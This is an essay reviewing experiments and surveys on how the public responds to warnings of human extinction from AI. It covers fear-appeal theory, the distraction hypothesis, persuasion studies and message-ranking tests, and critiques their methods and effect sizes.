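Forecasters could avoid the problem by extrapolating themselves and stating only the date, but an experiment with 2,440 US adults suggests this may not help much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that shorter timelines for AI made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly affected their estimates of when job losses would happen or which government responses they supported. The experiment was about work, though, and some respondents may have dismissed the dates because such fast progress seemed impossible.

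### Nothing in one's own life to compare it with

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced, citing the self-reference effect. In the original 1977 experiment, participants remembered adjectives best when they had considered whether the words described them. Many later studies repeated this finding about memory for words, but it doesn't show that people disbelieve whatever they can't relate to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues give no evidence that the effect applies to warnings about AI.

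*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected American public opinion even though nobody had lived through a nuclear war between superpowers. Trippenbach and colleagues respond to this obvious counterexample by noting that viewers knew the images of Hiroshima and that many people alive then remembered bombed cities. Their response is reasonable, but it makes their explanation hard to refute, because one can nearly always find some personal connection once a message has succeeded. Viewers of films about rebellious robots also have images to draw on, but Trippenbach and colleagues say those images make the danger seem like entertainment.

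A fair test of whether a lack of reference points causes disbelief would keep the danger the same and vary the personal detail. One group might read that an AI system disables the power grid, and another that it disables the grid in their own city, on a weekday, while their children are at school. If the lack of reference points is the cause, the second group should think the event more likely, even though adding details cannot make it more probable.

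### Eight billion lives

People's concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. Researchers first studied it in surveys about protecting wildlife and in charitable giving. Two groups have since looked for something like it in judgements of human extinction.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of 213 British participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order, only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from none to 80%. The majority's view is reasonable if deaths are all that matter, since the first step kills four times as many people, but it leaves out everyone who might have lived later. The share rose to 50% when Schubert and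 colleagues pointed out in a short text that survivors could rebuild and have a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as better than today in every way.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely human extinction was this century and how likely it would have to be to become society's highest priority. Americans' median answers were 5% and 30%. In a further experiment with 1,000 people, half first gave the same threshold for a disaster that would kill a city of one million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not reliably change whether people put extinction ahead of health care, education and three other issues.

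People responded to the size of the stakes when a question drew attention to it, but their priorities did not change. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, though their own averages leave some doubt. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction, the untreated group averaged 0.54 in this experiment but −0.68 in another experiment two months later.

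Both teams asked about extinction in general. Coleman and colleagues named advanced AI as one of several possible causes, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiments with AI alone. Scope insensitivity also does not explain disbelief well. A median estimate of 5% is high for the end of humanity, and people who give it have accepted that the danger exists. Their ranking of it below homelessness is what needs explaining.

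### From fear to action, or to denial

Fear appeals are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. The leading theory of how they work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They stop paying attention if it seems trivial or remote, but if it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether anything can be done.

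This second judgement is about efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether people can take it. If people believe both, they act to control the danger. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, deciding the danger is exaggerated or dismissing the speaker as a manipulator. The theory therefore predicts that a more frightening message helps when people believe they have a remedy and may backfire when they don't.

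A 1965 study of Yale students found that a frightening message led more people to act when it came with practical instructions. Leventhal and colleagues gave the students frightening information about tetanus and urged them to get vaccinated at the university's health centre. About 3% did, compared with about 28% of those who also received a map and advice on fitting the visit into their week. The students already knew where the centre was, so the map seems to have helped mainly by turning an intention into a plan. None of the students who received the instructions without the frightening information got vaccinated, although the groups were small.

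The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, *Appealing to Fear* by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. Fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to above about 61% of it. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

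Kok and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, arguing in part that an average over so many kinds of study cannot test the theory's central claim, that threat and efficacy depend on each other. To test that, researchers must vary both independently and measure what people do. An earlier analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found only six studies that did so, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Both sides agree that warnings should come with a remedy. Without one, Tannenbaum and colleagues would expect a warning to have a small positive effect, while Kok and colleagues would expect it to have no effect or to provoke denial.

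That disagreement is important here because an individual citizen can do little about superintelligence. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92% of respondents thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction. In another, people rated how far different actors could reduce it on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored highest at 5.78, followed by companies at 4.87, social movements at 3.99 and typical citizens at 3.04.

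The actions people can take against AI risk also differ from those studied in health research. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whereas a letter to a politician protects its writer only if thousands of others write too and the government then acts successfully, perhaps with the agreement of other countries. The writer may never learn whether the letter helped. Campaigners can raise efficacy somewhat by proposing a specific bill or a meeting on a set date, but they can't promise that the action will work.

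Billet's research fits the idea that a sense of control matters. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that people who felt they had personal control over the end of the world were more willing to accept dramatic government interventions. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe that their actions matter and that a utopia will follow. These are correlations, and few AI policy campaigns can offer a utopia. An experiment on AI messages could follow Peters, Ruiter and Kok's standard by randomly varying how severe the danger and how effective an available action sound, then counting how many people take that action.

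### Disbelief as a judgement

Explanations of this kind assume that the danger is real and that something prevents people from seeing it. But a person may have listened to the warnings and found the evidence weak. No AI system has come close to killing everyone, and the argument that one could depends on several uncertain steps. People have also heard many predictions of the end of the world, and none has come true.

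AI experts also disagree about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Their disagreement was partly linked to how much exposure they had to the main ideas of AI safety. This could mean that sceptics would worry more if they read more, or that people who find the ideas convincing keep reading. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers thought the wording and funding of another expert survey had biased it towards alarm.

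Skeptics also offer psychological explanations for why people warn about AI. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* discusses why well-informed people worry about dangers it describes as unrealistic, and cites incentives for predicting doom. Both sides may be right about some of their opponents, but having a motive to believe something does not make the belief false.

Researchers could tell avoidance from reasoned doubt by varying the predicted consequences of superintelligence, which shouldn't affect how likely people think it is. For example, everyone might read the same evidence that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2040. Half would then read that such a system would probably cure most diseases, and half that it would probably kill everyone. All would estimate how likely AI is to surpass human intelligence by that date. If the first group averaged 40% and the second 25%, the difference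 would suggest that people lowered their estimates because they disliked the consequence, as Turing supposed. If both groups averaged 25%, that would look more like ordinary doubt.

A second test would vary efficacy by telling only some readers of a warning about an action that is likely to help. All the readers would then estimate the danger if nobody acts. Knowing of a remedy is no reason to think a danger is more real, so higher estimates from the readers who were told of one would suggest that the others had been protecting themselves from fear. Researchers could also vary the quality of the argument. Reasoned sceptics should give higher estimates after a strong argument than after a weak one, while people who avoid the subject may reject both. Counting how many people decline to read a warning would be less informative, since people skip articles out of boredom as well as fear.

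Coleman and colleagues taught some participants to weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. They expected this training to make preventing extinction a higher priority, but it did not. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. The training may have made people more careful with probabilities. Or they may have realized that a 12% chance of such enormous harm would oblige them to put preventing extinction first, and lowered their estimates to avoid that conclusion. These explanations are hard to separate because the researchers didn't also ask for the probability of something harmless, where a similar drop would have pointed to greater care.

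## Whether warnings of extinction change what people believe

Critics of extinction warnings often accept that people listen to the warnings, but worry that people and governments then pay less attention to the harm AI is already doing. This claim is known as the distraction hypothesis. Two political scientists ran three large experiments to test it, and several smaller studies have measured how much a warning changes people's beliefs.

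### Who fears distraction, and why

The worry that warnings of extinction distract from AI's immediate harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to concerns that misguided fears about AI would divert resources, citing a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract from pressing current issues.

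The worry became a public dispute in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued for focusing on the real harm that AI causes rather than on "end-of-humanity hype". Such critics also say that talk of extinction suits technology companies. This is plausible, because companies can discuss hypothetical future machines instead of the faults in the products they sell now.

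A committee of the UK House of Lords also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee said these concerns must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation material, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds an objection from the global South that wealthy countries may work to prevent future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now.

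More recently, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the speculation in them hinders the regulation of present harms. They describe critics who think the debate uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that could go towards problems such as the monopoly power of large technology companies or the policing of vulnerable groups. As evidence that the warnings have influenced politics, they note that the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's words to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also note that the Center helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic harms from advanced models, which the state's governor vetoed.

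These examples show that extinction warnings reached politicians. To show that the warnings distracted them from present-day harms, Bareis and colleagues would also need to identify a measure against those harms that was displaced as a result, and neither example includes one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair question for an individual, but a parliament with one free week before the recess may have to choose which kind to address.

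Much of this criticism is aimed at institutions. But the hypothesis also implies that individuals who have just read about extinction will care less about bias or job losses, and a fairly inexpensive experiment can test that.

### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

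Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, the second's covered immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

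Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated only AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this rating mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three ratings in the last experiment.

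The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings, compared with no headlines. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass that threshold by chance even if none were true.

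| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
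| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about AI catastrophe came to think AI was somewhat more capable of causing one, and they didn't become consistently less worried about anything else. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant after adjustment. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, most of the seven should be negative.

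The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed statistical significance. Those participants thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Hoes and Gilardi looked for the same fall in the third, larger experiment and found a slight rise. Judging from the published p-value, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large drop in concern, but they can't exclude a small one.

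In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe and thought those harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if catastrophe means human extinction. This may be another case of the insensitivity to scale found in studies of extinction, or people may mark anything very bad near the top of a ten-point scale.

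Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe, but the increases they report are in how capable participants thought AI was. In the first experiment, the same headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms. Participants may have learned partly that AI is powerful, and a powerful technology can do more harm of any kind. If so, extinction warnings might slightly help campaigners against present-day harms, although the third experiment gives only weak support for this.

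### Newspaper space and political time

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to one danger crowds out another within a single person's mind. Participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, so someone who gave job losses an 8 could also give extinction an 8. An editor filling a front page, a minister with a fixed budget or a committee with ten days for hearings can't give more to one harm without giving less to another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It counts their result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

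Extinction warnings could distract readers from present-day harms by taking up limited news space, even if, as Hoes and Gilardi found, reading them does not directly lower concern about those harms. Suppose a newspaper runs five articles about AI each week, all on present-day harms, and these keep its readers' average concern about such harms at 7 out of 10 instead of 6. If the editor replaces them with five articles on extinction, concern drifts down to 6 because readers no longer see the articles that kept it higher. Hoes and Gilardi could not detect this effect because they compared people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing.

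Hoes qualified the result in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. To find out whether it displaces laws or research grants that address those problems, someone would have to count them. They could start by comparing the hours that legislatures spent on each kind of harm before and after May 2023, but both totals may well have risen because ChatGPT had recently made every aspect of AI more newsworthy.

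### Articles about AI's benefits and risks

In May 2024, American researchers tested a stronger message than five headlines on a national sample matched to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. All respondents read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group of 1,330 read nothing else. Another 829 people also read an invented 426-word news article on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another 877 instead read a 405-word one that covered the same topics but described errors, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

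On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67. The article on benefits raised them by 0.40 and 0.24, so the article on risks moved people roughly two to three times as far. Only the article on risks changed views on regulation, raising support for federal regulation by 0.21. It also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22 and raised by 0.31 their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications.

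These estimated effects are probably somewhat too large. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This removed impatient respondents from the other two groups only, so the groups were no longer quite alike. It may also be why the control group is so much bigger. The full-length article on risks covered familiar harms rather than extinction, and an article on extinction might change opinion more or less.

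A brief mention of extinction seems to have very little effect on support for developing AI. In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), one group read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence. But the sentence gave no reasons, so people who had never thought about the subject had little cause to change their minds.

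### Human-like wording and a "Doomsday" packet

Some critics suspect that the way people write about AI affects readers' beliefs more than the arguments do. Writers often say that a model "thinks" or "decides", and this anthropomorphic language (words that attribute human qualities to nonhuman things) might make it easier to imagine a machine turning on its makers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes readers' views.

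Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages neutrally explaining either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Each text came in two versions. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

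Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence that human-like wording had little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures. The result for the remaining measure was inconclusive.

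To check whether people's views could shift at all in one sitting, without which this null result would mean little, Hou and colleagues gave another group a packet they labelled "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures. The 97 readers who passed the reading test came to view AI's effect on society much less favourably (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (about 37).

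The result on societal impact is the more reliable of the two, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues used a different set of questions the second time to avoid repetition, and everyone received the two sets in the same order. If the second set led to more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday readers with those who read a neutral packet would have controlled for this, but the researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

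There was no clear evidence that reading several pages on catastrophic risk changed people's views on whether humans would lose control of AI, the measure closest to extinction. With only 97 people, the data weren't clear evidence of no change either. Such material can apparently worsen people's opinion of AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger it describes. Polls that ask whether AI is good or bad for society may therefore show a warning's effect when questions about its content do not.

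### Tests with explicit warnings of extinction

Two other studies used articles or videos about the danger to humanity and asked participants directly about the risk. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of her master's dissertation at Oxford, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans. A control group read nothing about the risk. The other three groups read articles explaining that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article focused on the danger, one focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

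All three articles raised perceived existential risk, the frightening one most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect. Roniger advises caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and was unsure which statistical analysis to use. Each tone was also represented by only one article, so something else in the texts might explain the differences.

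The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults. *Paper summary: The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* describes Alexia Georgiadis's ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read or watched one item, and estimated again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no comparison group, and most participants could probably guess the desired answer.

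Her participants also ranked the events they thought might cause human extinction. After seeing the warning, an average of 40% either mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before. This measure is one-sided because Georgiadis counted anyone who moved AI down the list as showing no effect. But it does show whether people think of AI without being prompted, which the percentages don't. When the Observatory asked people to name three likely causes of extinction, over 90% named nothing to do with AI or robots. It is therefore hard to treat the 13.5% average as a settled belief. Many participants may have been estimating the risk for the first time because they were asked to, and such estimates are easy to change.

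### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience had thought about the subject far more. At the event on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be better able to interpret human values because they learn from human writing. Audience members asked questions afterwards.

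Among the 89 people whose two answers Kestin and Soares could match, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they said they had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
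|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About nine-tenths of the overall rise came from the 46 people in the first two rows. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. By the end of the evening, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

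The bottom row is weak evidence that expertise protects people from persuasion, because it depends on two people out of ten. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Listeners who found the talk surprising might have decided that they had known little beforehand, and those who were unmoved might have decided that they already knew it all. This could have produced some of the gradient even if actual familiarity made no difference.

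The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in a 2024 survey. Soares and Kestin wrote the study and were also the two people on stage, where Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and Kestin chaired the discussion. The figures may still be right, but the study had no control group to check them against.

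In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". There was a slight trend towards more concern but no significant effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

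Not all of Field's experts had heard the arguments before. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. If novelty alone made warnings persuasive, many of these experts should have changed their minds, but some raised objections instead. One complained that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suspects that people are defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs. Knowing a lot about machine learning may also give people reasons, good or bad, to reject an argument that is new to them.

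### How large the effects are, and how long they last

The studies used different questions and scales, so the table shows each change as a percentage of the scale's range. A five-point scale has a range of four points, so a rise of 0.28 points is 7%. This is a cruder measure than standard deviations.

| Study | What people read or heard | Change | Share of scale | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
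| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Five headlines on catastrophe | AI's capability to cause catastrophe: +0.28 (1–5) | 7% | Yes |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Five headlines on catastrophe | The same: +0.25 (1–5) | 6% | Yes |
| US experiment, May 2024 | Article on AI's risks, without extinction | Expected impact of AI: −0.80 (1–7) | 13% | Yes, but not quite alike |
| Roniger | Frightening article on catastrophe | Highest risk rating: 9% of people, against 2% | – | Yes |
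| Georgiadis | Article or video on extinction | Chance of extinction: 13.5% to 20.3% | 7% | No |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk and discussion, about an hour | Chance of extinction or disempowerment: 50.5% to 56.9% | 6% | No |
| Hou and colleagues | "Doomsday" packet | Less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) | – | No |

The last row has no share because a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

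Four of the five shares are 6% or 7%, although the material ranged from a minute of reading to an hour of discussion. I would expect an hour of discussion to have a larger effect than five headlines, so the similarity is probably partly a coincidence.

The Harvard audience started with high estimates, and most had heard the arguments before. Those who hadn't changed their estimates about twice as much as the average. The measured effect of headlines also depends on the scale. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale for the capability question in the third experiment, the change was only 3% and no longer significant after adjustment.

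Even a shift of 6% or 7% can matter across a whole population, but the same average can come from very different patterns. A rise of seven points might mean that everyone became slightly more worried, or that one person in ten went from 10% to 80% while the rest ignored the warning. A campaigner who needs a majority might prefer the first pattern, while one who needs a few committed supporters would prefer the second. At Harvard, most people did not change their answers, and those who did often moved by a whole answer category, which meant 20 points in the middle of the range.

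None of these studies shows how long the change lasts, because all of them measured it in the same session as the warning, usually within minutes. Georgiadis did not investigate duration, though she cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in under five months but excluded earlier participants from the later ones, so nobody was surveyed again later. The same limit applies to tests of the distraction hypothesis, because attention might shift over months of repeated coverage even if five headlines don't shift it.

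The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. Among the tests of extinction warnings, the exceptions are the 1,500 Britons in Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment and the Dutch participants in Georgiadis's surveys. Recent experiments that cover more of Europe have been about work. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to learn why AI's economic effects had not become a more polarising political issue. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that Granulo, Raff and Fuchs found that seeing AI as a replacement for human labour made people regard democracy as less legitimate and take less part in politics. A message about a present-day harm can evidently affect beliefs well outside its subject, but researchers have not yet tested whether a message about extinction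 does the same.

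## Which messages make people want to act

Many real voters resemble Ruth, the invented schoolteacher who took the extinction risk seriously but put the cost of housing first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the online magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, because 25% expected extinction without naming AI. AI was a top issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction and 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both shares approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on people's priorities.

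### AI as part of other problems

Campaigners care about salience because politicians can more safely ignore voters on issues that those voters don't rank highly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on such issues, and expect this to favour the technology industry, which has a powerful lobby in Washington.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that encourages the public to act on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. But many were worried when asked about particular effects. According to the press release for the foundation's report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), 60% were concerned about AI replacing human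 relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in this survey and others. Asking about one danger at a time therefore produces nearly equal levels of concern for all three, and it doesn't show which would matter most to people who had to choose.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem, which would explain why people on lower incomes worry about it more. Seismic said that concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream because people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about. That is possible, but someone who expects AI to worsen unemployment may still blame the government for unemployment and vote accordingly.

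Swedes seem to think similarly. According to the think tank Futurion (2026), they saw war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and expected AI to worsen both. They were more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries surveyed in 2025.

AI has ranked much higher in other surveys. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration. Asking about the coming years probably favours problems that people expect to grow. In Chapman University's spring 2026 survey, which asked Americans how much they feared each item on a long list, AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list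 of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt officials came first, and a general financial collapse also ranked above AI's effect on the economy. People may have been reacting to the politics and economics in these questions as much as to the AI.

### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which topics might turn concern into action. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using demographic quotas, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six topics: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

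Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which was most likely and which was least likely to make the respondent act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. Researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw each message about three times and each theme about ten times.

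A simple score for a message is:

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

In an invented example, 100 people each answer one question that shows the same four messages.

| Message about | Chosen as most | Chosen as least | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

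A score of +1 would mean that everyone chose the message as most likely to make them act, and −1 that everyone chose it as least likely. Zero means that people made the two choices equally often, which is also how Trippenbach and colleagues interpret it. Researchers often replace this simple count with a statistical model of the same choices.

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often chose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least likely to make them act, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the result for that theme depends less on the wording of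 any one message.

### How much the ranking shows

The four scores in the invented example would add up to zero however persuasive the messages were. Suppose a campaigner sent each message to a separate group of 1,000 people and received 60 signatures for jobs, 58 for children, 56 for weapons and 54 for extinction. If respondents could sense these small differences, they would all put extinction last and it would score −1, even though it drew only six fewer signatures than the jobs message. It would also score −1 if it had drawn no signatures at all. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their method can only show that it is less effective than the other five themes.

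A study that let people rate each danger separately gives some idea of how concerned they are in absolute terms. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). *Study Report*, by Travis M., ranks superintelligence 13th, but its average rating was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). All the other concerns also averaged above 2, except the suffering of AI systems, which came last.

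The table compares the two rankings where their subjects roughly match, and adds some subjects that only one study covered.

| Subject | Place among 6 themes (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Place among 16 concerns (Travis M.) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | – | 1 |
| Scams and manipulation | – | 2 |
| Authoritarian control | – | 3 |
| Jobs | 1 | 4 |
| Children | 2 | – |
| Inequality | 4 or 5 | 11 |
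| Extinction or superintelligence | 6 | 13 |
| Relationships with AI | – | 15 |

Jobs ranked above inequality in both studies, and inequality ranked above extinction or superintelligence. This agreement is some evidence that the order isn't just a product of forced choice, although many neighbouring concerns in the Clearer Thinking study were too close to rank reliably. But the message test had no separate themes for that study's top three concerns, so jobs and children may have ranked highest only because stronger themes were left out. Relationships worried more people than unemployment did in Seismic's survey but ranked 15th in the Clearer Thinking study. Seismic asked about AI replacing human relationships, while Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions. People may find replacement more alarming because it could happen to everyone.

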